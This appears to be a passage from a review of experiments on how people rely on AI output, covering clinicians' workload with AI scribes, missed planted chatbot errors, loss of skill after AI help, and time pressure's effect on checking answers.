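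The other trial was at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, where 66 clinicians received a scribe in three randomly chosen waves. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, report that scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points. UW Health's announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, says that task load also improved but gives no figure, so the trial is better evidence about burnout than about mental effort.

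Clinicians may also overestimate the time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot without random assignment. Software logs showed that clinicians saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In a survey, most participants reported saving hours a week on records outside clinic time. The comparison is loose because the logs covered only frequent users, while the survey covered everyone, but the gap is in the same direction as in the speedup study.

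Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of AI and clinicians' workload or burnout, 13 of which tested AI scribes. Ratings generally improved with scribes, though most of these studies had no control group and relied on volunteers who were keen to try the technology. When the reviewers pooled two studies that reported separate parts of the NASA-TLX, clinicians felt significantly less rushed and reported less effort. Mental demand also appeared to fall, but the result was compatible with no change or a rise. Some of the relief may therefore come from feeling less hurried rather than having less to think about.

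Other kinds of clinical AI had mixed results. When radiologists began using a tool that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans, their workload ratings did not change significantly, but their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Staff in a children's emergency department rated their workload at 57 after AI alerts for sepsis were introduced, up from 43. In a simulation, a computerised guide to massive blood transfusion produced lower workload ratings than the paper version.

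One possible explanation for these differences is that some tools replace work while others add to it. A scribe writes a note that the doctor would otherwise write, and the transfusion guide replaces a paper one. The radiologist still has to read the scan and now has to consider the software's marks too, and a sepsis alert gives a busy nurse one more thing to assess. But the studies used different designs and small samples, and none set out to test this explanation.

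### Fatigue from supervising AI

When an AI takes over work, someone still has to check its output. Gong and colleagues call this the "verification burden" and worry that it could cancel out the effort saved. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic argument that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor the machine. People find it hard to sustain this attention, especially when the output is well written and usually right. A clinician might therefore tire from checking notes and still miss errors.

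This is still a hypothesis, since none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated questionnaire. The lower exhaustion scores at UW Health suggest that any burden from checking a scribe's notes was smaller than the relief from not writing them, at least over a few months. But clinicians may also have felt less tired because they had stopped reading the notes closely. Physicians in the two-scribe trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so there were errors for a careful reader to find. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to plant errors in the notes and record both how many the clinicians caught and how tired they felt.

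The scribe trials are also a poor guide to supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. A doctor checks a single note about a conversation she has just had, while someone overseeing several agents may have far more output to check and may not have seen any of the work that produced it.

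## Do people check a chatbot's answers when they have time?

Many people don't check a chatbot's answers, even when they have plenty of time. Shaw and Nave planted errors in a chatbot's answers to short reasoning puzzles, and people who consulted it with no time limit usually copied the errors. People caught about twice as many when they could earn money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right, so part of the problem is that people don't bother to check. Even then, they missed more than half of the errors.

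### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave used the same basic procedure in all three experiments. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer like the 10-cent ball, and typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. Those with access to AI had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use as much as they wanted or not at all.

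The chatbot behaved normally unless someone asked about the puzzle on the screen. Hidden instructions then made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It presented the wrong answers confidently, so its tone did not show that they were wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on a little over half of the puzzles. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it had the right answer and 31.5 percent when it had the wrong one. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

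When people did ask the chatbot, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Some of them must have compared the advice with their own reasoning, or they would have followed right and wrong answers equally often. But the difference is small for puzzles that are so easy to check.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they copied its answer 79.8 percent of the time, but many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. We can estimate how often the chatbot misled them. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect when people didn't consult it, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on the puzzles where they did. So for every 100 wrong answers that people received, they copied about 80,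 and in about 27 cases they would have solved the puzzle on their own. In most of the other cases, they would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

The chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who worked alone rated their overall confidence at 65.3, and those with the chatbot rated theirs at 77.0, 11.7 points higher. Some of this increase was justified, because access to the chatbot raised average accuracy by about 5 points, but confidence rose by more than twice that. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident, as we would expect if they rarely noticed the errors.

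### What payment and feedback change

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would catch more errors if they had a reason to. They recruited 450 people online. One group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other group got no bonus or feedback. Everyone also did one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot.

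| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

*The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The last two also include puzzles on which they could have consulted it but did not.*

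People given payment and feedback rejected twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones, so they had not simply become suspicious of it. They also tended to reject it for good reasons. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave the correct answer instead about 37 percent and a different wrong answer only about 5 percent of the time.

Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, so both groups should have been about equally good at the puzzles. The group without payment or feedback could therefore have caught many of the errors it missed. This is good evidence that people often fail to reflect because they are unwilling rather than unable to.

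However, wrong advice still hurt performance when people had incentives. People with payment and feedback solved 64.2 percent of puzzles without the chatbot but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. The gap in the other group was about 12 points. These estimates are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that incentives narrowed the gap. People with incentives seem to have caught more errors mainly because they worked harder on all the puzzles, which helped them just as much when they had no chatbot.

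The chatbot, which was wrong half the time, also seems to have been more useful to people who weren't trying hard. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people without payment or feedback solved 49.6 percent of puzzles when the chatbot was available, about 7 points more than without it. People who had both did about equally well with or without it (63.3 and 64.2 percent, respectively).

Shaw and Nave included feedback partly to test whether people follow a chatbot simply because they believe it is accurate. If so, people should follow it less once they learn that it makes mistakes. They did, but they still accepted most of its errors, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence that surrender persists. The test was not very demanding, because someone who consulted the chatbot on half of the six available puzzles would have met only one or two wrong answers and had few chances to use what she had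 learned.

The same people received both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback in their film quiz. In one experiment, they reminded participants of the ten-cent gains and losses before every question. These participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions and got 16 percent right, compared with 5.27 questions and 11 percent for those without payments. In the experiment that displayed the advice automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7 percent to 14 percent.

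In both experiments, people without AI got about 27 percent right whether or not money was at stake, although payment had produced a small gain in an earlier experiment. Because money could not improve anyone's memory of a film, it seems to have led people with AI to use knowledge they would otherwise have set aside, though some may have looked the answers up elsewhere.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their own judgement. This seems only partly right. With money at stake, people who had AI still got roughly half as many answers right as people who didn't. The ten-cent reward may have been too small to overcome their reluctance, or a confident wrong answer from the AI may make a vague memory harder to recognise as correct. A larger reward would help to tell these explanations apart, because it should close the gap if the problem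 is only motivation.

People at work usually have reasons other than a few cents to care about mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research on automated aids, in which people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they were accountable for their accuracy. An office worker whose manager will question her about the suppliers may check more carefully than someone who will never hear about the report again.

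### Trust, ability and habits

People also differ in how much they check. After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave gave participants short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition. Participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from all three experiments, including one that tested a time limit, for a total of 1,372 people.

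Trust had the strongest association with copying the chatbot's errors. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, each additional standard deviation of trust more than quadrupled the odds that they copied its answer rather than correcting it. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition roughly halved those odds, and fluid intelligence lowered them slightly more. The first experiment alone was probably too small to show the link with need for cognition.

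The association with fluid intelligence suggests that ability matters as well as willingness, since people can correct an answer only if they can find a better one. The result for trust is harder to interpret because people rated their trust after using the chatbot, and those who caught a mistake might have reported less trust as a result. To find out whether trust leads people to check less, researchers would have to measure trust beforehand or change it experimentally.

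In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied longer-term habits by surveying 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025. The students rated how much they trusted generative AI and how routinely they used it for coursework. They also rated their critical thinking, their need to understand why an answer works, and their habits of reflection, such as noticing gaps in their understanding.

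Students who trusted AI more used it more, and heavier users reported less of all three habits. A student who used AI one standard deviation more than another would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on reflection, 0.4 lower on critical thinking and 0.2 lower on the need to understand. Students who liked technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and experience with AI did not seem to protect against it.

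Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use weakens students' intellectual habits, which makes them rely on AI even more. But they surveyed each student only once, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish causation. Students who never liked puzzling over problems may use AI more. Shaw and Nave's first experiment makes this plausible, since people with a lower need for cognition consulted the chatbot more often. The measures also depend on how students see themselves. A student who takes pride in thinking independently may overstate how much she reflects and understate how often she asks ChatGPT. Even accurate answers about study habits wouldn't measure how often students catch a chatbot's mistakes.

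### Doctors trained to evaluate AI

People who know a subject well and have learned how AI fails should be among the best at catching its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

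Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, or 12.5 minutes per case on average. They had their usual reference sources and could also consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 got the unaltered recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in then graded the work, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

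According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who could see only error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who could see the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors in the error-free group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent in the other group.

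Only half of the cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole adjusted difference, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each. The trial is small, but this is a large effect for trained professionals who had several minutes per case and could consult other sources.

The 28-point gap compares doctors who had wrong advice with doctors who had correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done on those cases alone. A doctor who noticed an error and worked out the diagnosis herself could still score lower than a colleague who was given a good answer. The baseline made a large difference in the first puzzle experiment, where the share of puzzles people solved was 39.5 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14.3 points lower than for people working alone.

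Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so we also can't tell whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have missed even more errors. But the 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice.

### When it makes sense not to check

The chatbots in these experiments made far more errors than people normally encounter. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to answer about half of the questions wrongly. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that nearly always failed their film questions. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, although all of them failed the hardest question.

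Whether people are better off with AI depends heavily on how often it is wrong. In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, it would have raised their average accuracy by about 23 points. A chatbot would have lowered their average only if it had been right less than about 36 percent of the time.

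However, people may check a chatbot less if it is usually right, because research on automated aids finds that people scrutinise them less as they come to trust them. Someone whose chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong may therefore be less likely to catch an error than someone whose chatbot gets one in two wrong. AI could then improve people's work on average while making the remaining errors harder to find. Marcoccia and colleagues say that no one has tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct.

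Another objection is that the puzzles are designed to mislead, and that the planted errors matched people's own intuitions. A mistake in an office report may be easier to notice if it conflicts with what the worker expected. But the puzzles are also unusually easy to check because they contain all the information a person needs, while the office worker has to open three price lists to check the chatbot's totals. Shaw and Nave accept that the puzzles capture a specific form of reasoning and call for experiments with other tasks. In the physician trial, where the cases called for medical knowledge, doctors still did worse with flawed advice.

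Finally, checking takes time, and skipping it is sometimes sensible. Suppose that checking a puzzle takes 30 seconds and always produces the correct answer, which is worth 20 cents. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, checking earns an average of 10 cents per puzzle, or $12 an hour. If it is wrong once in 20 answers, checking earns an average of 1 cent, or $1.20 an hour, and many people would reasonably rather finish sooner. The participants without payment or feedback earned no bonus for checking, so it isn't very surprising that they checked so little.

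This argument is weaker when mistakes are serious. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient, so even a small chance of error can justify several minutes of checking. The office worker's case is somewhere in between. Most of the chatbot's totals may be right, but if she has an hour and the firm will be paying the supplier for three years, it is worth opening the price lists.

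## What do people remember and manage alone after using AI?

The office worker may have to compare suppliers again next year, perhaps without a chatbot. She should do as well as a colleague who made the first comparison by hand if the chatbot saved her only needless effort, such as adding up columns, but worse if it replaced thinking that would have taught her the job. Researchers test this by letting some people work with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. They need the comparison group because people improve with practice, so someone can do better after using AI than before and still have learned less than she would have without it.

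### Ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, then three more. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Nobody had help with the last three problems.

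Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem. Because wrong guesses carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment used similar problems. In the third, participants compared two short texts to answer reading questions. They had access to AI for the first five questions but not for the last three.

| | Solved after using AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by controls |
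|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*Averages for the three final problems. "After using AI" covers everyone who had access to it. The difference in skipping in the second experiment was not statistically significant.*

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone did unaided at the start. The gap was then 6 points instead of 16, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

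Skipped problems counted as wrong, so part of the gap comes from people giving up. But people who had used AI also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted, getting about 83 percent right in the reading experiment, compared with 90 percent for controls.

### Why people did worse

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers lead people to expect problems to take less time, so ordinary work feels slow and asking the AI again becomes more tempting. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not measure how long participants expected the problems to take or how able they felt.

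A simpler explanation for the fractions results is that the controls had more practice. They had worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves, and one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier one. Someone who had copied the answer the first time had less reason to remember the method. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results, because five questions are unlikely to make an adult a much better reader, though they may teach someone how the questions work.

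People may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. In the last two experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked examples or reading tips, then removing it before the final problems. But losing a page of tips is not much like losing an assistant that answers everything. Annoyance should fade after a break, while a lack of practice should still matter the next day. The researchers tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so we can't tell which explains the results.

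In the last two experiments, the researchers also gave the groups different instructions. They urged controls to take their time working through the solutions and encouraged the other group to use the AI. Some of the controls' persistence may have come from following this advice. The experiments are good evidence that a few minutes with AI can hurt the work people do straight afterwards, but much weaker evidence that AI changes their expectations.

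### Hints and answers

After the second fraction experiment, people with access to AI reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as controls, and skipped 5 percent, compared with 13 percent for those who mainly asked for answers.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so asking for hints may not explain why those who did so performed better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are "not necessarily causal". They point out that all the groups did about equally well on the opening problems, but three easy problems are a weak test of skill or determination. The 37 people who had the AI and never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than controls, although neither group had used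 AI. People who choose not to use available AI are probably better at fractions or more determined than average, and the same may be true of people who ask only for hints.

Researchers can test hints more fairly by deciding who gets them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school maths students. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 17 percent lower on a later unaided exam than students who practised without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did not do detectably worse than those without AI. Self-selection can't explain this result, so it is much better evidence for hints.

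However, not every small piece of help is useful. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again. Depending on the group, the AI could reveal the position of one object or three. It was always correct, but participants lost points for each request.

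Once the AI was gone, people who had been offered three positions did about as well as people who had never had AI. Those offered a single position did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and sometimes it only repeated one of the clues. It also didn't explain the method, as a good tutor's hint would.

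The researchers also compared people who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of the puzzles with non-users who had started at a similar level. The heavy users later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the non-users placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Lighter users did at least as well as similar non-users. But these comparisons are correlational. Someone who got bored halfway through might have asked for more help and also done worse at the end.

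*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied the price of help in a follow-up with 124 people. People offered cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those offered expensive help (6.7 requests against 3.3), though this difference could have been due to chance. Afterwards they were as accurate as people who had never had AI, but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92. In a statistical model, improvement was linked to the share of time people worked alone before asking for help, but not to how often they asked. Participants partly chose that share themselves, so the model doesn't prove that thinking first causes people to learn more.

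### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

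The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The group with AI finished only about two minutes faster on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in its account of the study that the largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while they worked, and the researchers think that fixing those errors helped them learn. This gap is worrying because programmers need the same skill to check code that an AI has written.

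Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
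| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but not to a particular way of using it. The best score comes from just two people. Those who relied on AI to fix errors may have done so because they were already lost, which would explain both their slow work and their low scores. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, so their approach may have helped them learn for little extra time.

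### Chatbots and web search

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from chatbots with learning from ordinary web search in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that in most of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to learn about a topic, such as growing vegetables, from a chatbot or from Google links. Participants could take as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend. Chatbot users felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts.

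According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 readers who did not know where the advice came from rated chatbot users' advice as less helpful than web search users' advice, and were less willing to follow the chatbot users' advice.

One possible reason is that Google users saw more varied information. To test this, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a chatbot-style summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes this experiment and another that compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries. In both, people who read the summaries gave shallower advice. Adding links to the chatbot's replies did not solve the problem, perhaps because only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants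 in that experiment clicked on any, as Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports.

Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find and combine information themselves. But they judged depth of learning mainly from the advice participants wrote and from what participants said they had learned. Someone who writes an imaginary friend only two lines of advice about a vegetable garden may know little or may not care much about the task. People using AI summaries also spent less time learning, so the experiments don't show whether they would have learned less in the same amount of time.

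An experiment that did test knowledge had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain remained a week later. Fan notes that students who had the AI explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had AI, though the students chose how to use it.

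These findings may differ because the effect of AI depends on what it replaces. GPT-5 could do the fraction exercises for people, and the programmers' assistant could write their code. Contractor and Reyes's students needed an explanation of something new, and getting one may have helped them the way worked solutions help novices.

Some experiments have found no clear effect of AI use on later performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI finished a game round holding 27 of 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without it. In later rounds alone, they did not reliably do better or worse, but they rated their own unaided performance higher than the other group rated theirs. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that access to a chatbot during learning did not significantly lower scores on a later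 unaided test.

### Whether the effects last

Liu and colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin, tested people within minutes, so their results can't show whether anyone lost a lasting skill. Longer randomised trials suggest that some of the harm lasts. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui with 120 people. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

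Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month trial with over 200 members of chess clubs. Everyone received automatic tips during games, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for more help, including the best move. This group improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for the others, and the gap remained weeks after training ended. They used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four turns. Because every player had some AI help, the trial shows how getting answers on demand reduced learning, not how AI as a whole affects it.

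Evidence covering longer periods is observational. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that Chinese students' homework scores rose by 18 percent within six months of first using AI, while their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. The full drop in their entrance exam scores took about two years to appear. But the students chose when to start using AI, and some may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

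Most of this research is about people learning something, and there is less evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in several clinics. When doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of procedures before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors may have become less skilled, but the study had no comparison group to rule out other changes over the same period.

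## Why might time pressure change how people use AI?

A deadline can change whether people consult an AI, whether they follow its answer and whether they catch its errors, and one of these can change without the others. Suppose an office worker has 100 short questions to answer and a chatbot that gets one in five wrong. With plenty of time, she asks it about 50 of them, receives 10 wrong answers and catches 4, so 6 of the chatbot's errors end up in her work. If a deadline leads her to ask about 75 and she stays just as careful, she receives 15 wrong answers, catches 6 and misses 9. If she is so rushed that she asks about only 20, she receives 4 wrong answers, and even if she catches just 1, only 3 end up in her work. However, she may make more mistakes of her own on the other 80 questions.

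Following the AI more often doesn't necessarily mean catching fewer errors. A rushed person may accept more good advice as well as more bad advice, and do better overall. She may also notice that an answer is wrong but use it anyway because she has no time to find a better one.

### Cheaper ways to decide

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people choose when they are in a hurry. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used a computer simulation to compare ten ways of choosing between options. The most thorough was to score each option on every feature, multiply each score by the feature's importance, and add up the results. An easier method was to take the most important feature, discard every option that fell short on it, and repeat with the next feature until one option was left. A buyer using this method might first drop every supplier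 above a certain price, then every supplier that delivers too slowly.

The researchers simulated time pressure by limiting how many mental steps, such as reading or comparing values, each method could take. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice scored 0 and the thorough method with unlimited steps scored 100. Under the tightest limit, the thorough method dropped to about 20 in one set of problems, while the elimination method only fell from 69 to 56. The thorough method did badly because it often ran out of steps before looking at all the options. A shortcut can therefore be more accurate when time is very short.

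Payne and colleagues watched 16 students choose between gambles whose details were hidden in boxes on a screen. With a 15-second limit, the students opened about 17 boxes per decision instead of 35, spent less time on each, and concentrated more on the likeliest outcome. They also seemed to switch to comparing the gambles one feature at a time. Another 10 students, given 25 seconds, sped up but did not change their method. The researchers suggest that people first work faster, then look at less information, and change strategy only if that isn't enough. This order is still a hypothesis because it comes from comparing two small groups, and even at 15 seconds the most direct measure of switching narrowly missed statistical significance.

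If people respond the same way when using AI, a moderate deadline should lead them to check its answers faster or less completely, and only a severe one should stop them checking. But AI may also make it easier to go straight to not checking, because someone can accept its answer without looking at the problem, whereas the students still had to look at the gambles to use their shortcuts.

### Intuition and anchoring

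Deadlines can also make people rely more on intuition. The argument "All mammals breathe air, dogs breathe air, so dogs are mammals" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, as replacing "dogs" with "snakes" shows. In one experiment, people who had 10 seconds to judge arguments like this were more swayed by whether the conclusion was believable and made fewer logically correct decisions. However, later experiments found that people can sometimes answer in line with logic and probability even under a very tight deadline. In Bilancini and colleagues' study, too, rushed participants made more mistakes but didn't give more of the tempting answers.

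Relying more on intuition wouldn't necessarily make people follow AI more. A rushed person might accept answers that sound plausible and reject those that sound odd. She would then probably miss errors that match her intuition, such as the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but also reject some correct answers that surprise her.

Anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a starting number, gives a clearer reason to expect people to follow AI more under time pressure. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated how many there were, and their estimates stayed too close to the wheel's number. One explanation is that people start from the number they are given and adjust away from it in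 steps, but stop too early. If each step takes time, a deadline should make them stop even earlier.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust less from an anchor when they are penalized for taking longer. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave. In the second experiment, they first said whether it would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. When they lost points for inaccurate predictions but not for time, they moved 44 percent of the way from the anchor to the correct answer. When they also lost points for every second they took, they moved only 32 percent.

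People also adjusted more when errors were penalized. Lieder and colleagues argue that stopping early may therefore be a sensible use of limited time rather than a flaw in reasoning. Their results are good evidence that people respond to penalties for time and error, but they tested only two levels of each, so the results can't show how finely people balance speed against accuracy.

An AI's answer could act as an anchor too. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed 47 people an AI's predictions of whether students would pass a class and asked them to make their own. The researchers had reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight students, making them wrong. People rejected 48 percent of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They rejected only about 10 percent of the AI's other predictions, however long they had,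 so extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree with the AI in general.

Anchoring would explain this, but so would reasonable trust in the AI. Someone with 10 seconds may not have time to form her own view of a student, and Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate. Unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, an AI's answer is usually evidence about the right answer, so staying close to it isn't necessarily a bias.

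### Reliance as a trade-off

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between doing a task alone, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. The first two take effort and time, while the third takes almost none but risks an error. On this account, people weigh these pros and cons, perhaps without being aware of it, and choose the strategy that seems most worthwhile.

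In five experiments, a total of 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 percent of the time, which was about as accurate as people were on their own. When people saw only the suggested exit, they overrelied more on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, as we would expect if people check less when checking is harder. In the largest mazes, they overrelied less when the AI's proposed route was drawn on the maze, because they could see whether the line went through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") were laborious to follow and did not reduce overreliance. People also overrelied less when the bonus for a correct answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

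None of these experiments had a deadline, but the account implies that a deadline would give people more reason to skip checking, because a minute used to check one answer is no longer available for another. This should matter most when checking is slow. Vasconcelos and colleagues also showed 15 people a version in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them followed the AI's wrong suggestions. A rushed person might still notice a blue line but give up on a long list of written directions.

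### When accepting unchecked answers pays

A shortage of time can change the best strategy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker has 20 minutes to answer 60 questions with help from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. It takes her 20 seconds to get and accept an answer. Checking the answer too brings the total to a minute and raises her accuracy to 92 percent.

| | Accept every answer | Check every answer |
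|---|---|---|
| Questions finished in 20 minutes | 60 | 20 |
| Correct | 48 | 18.4 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.6 |

*Illustrative figures. The answers she checks are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.*

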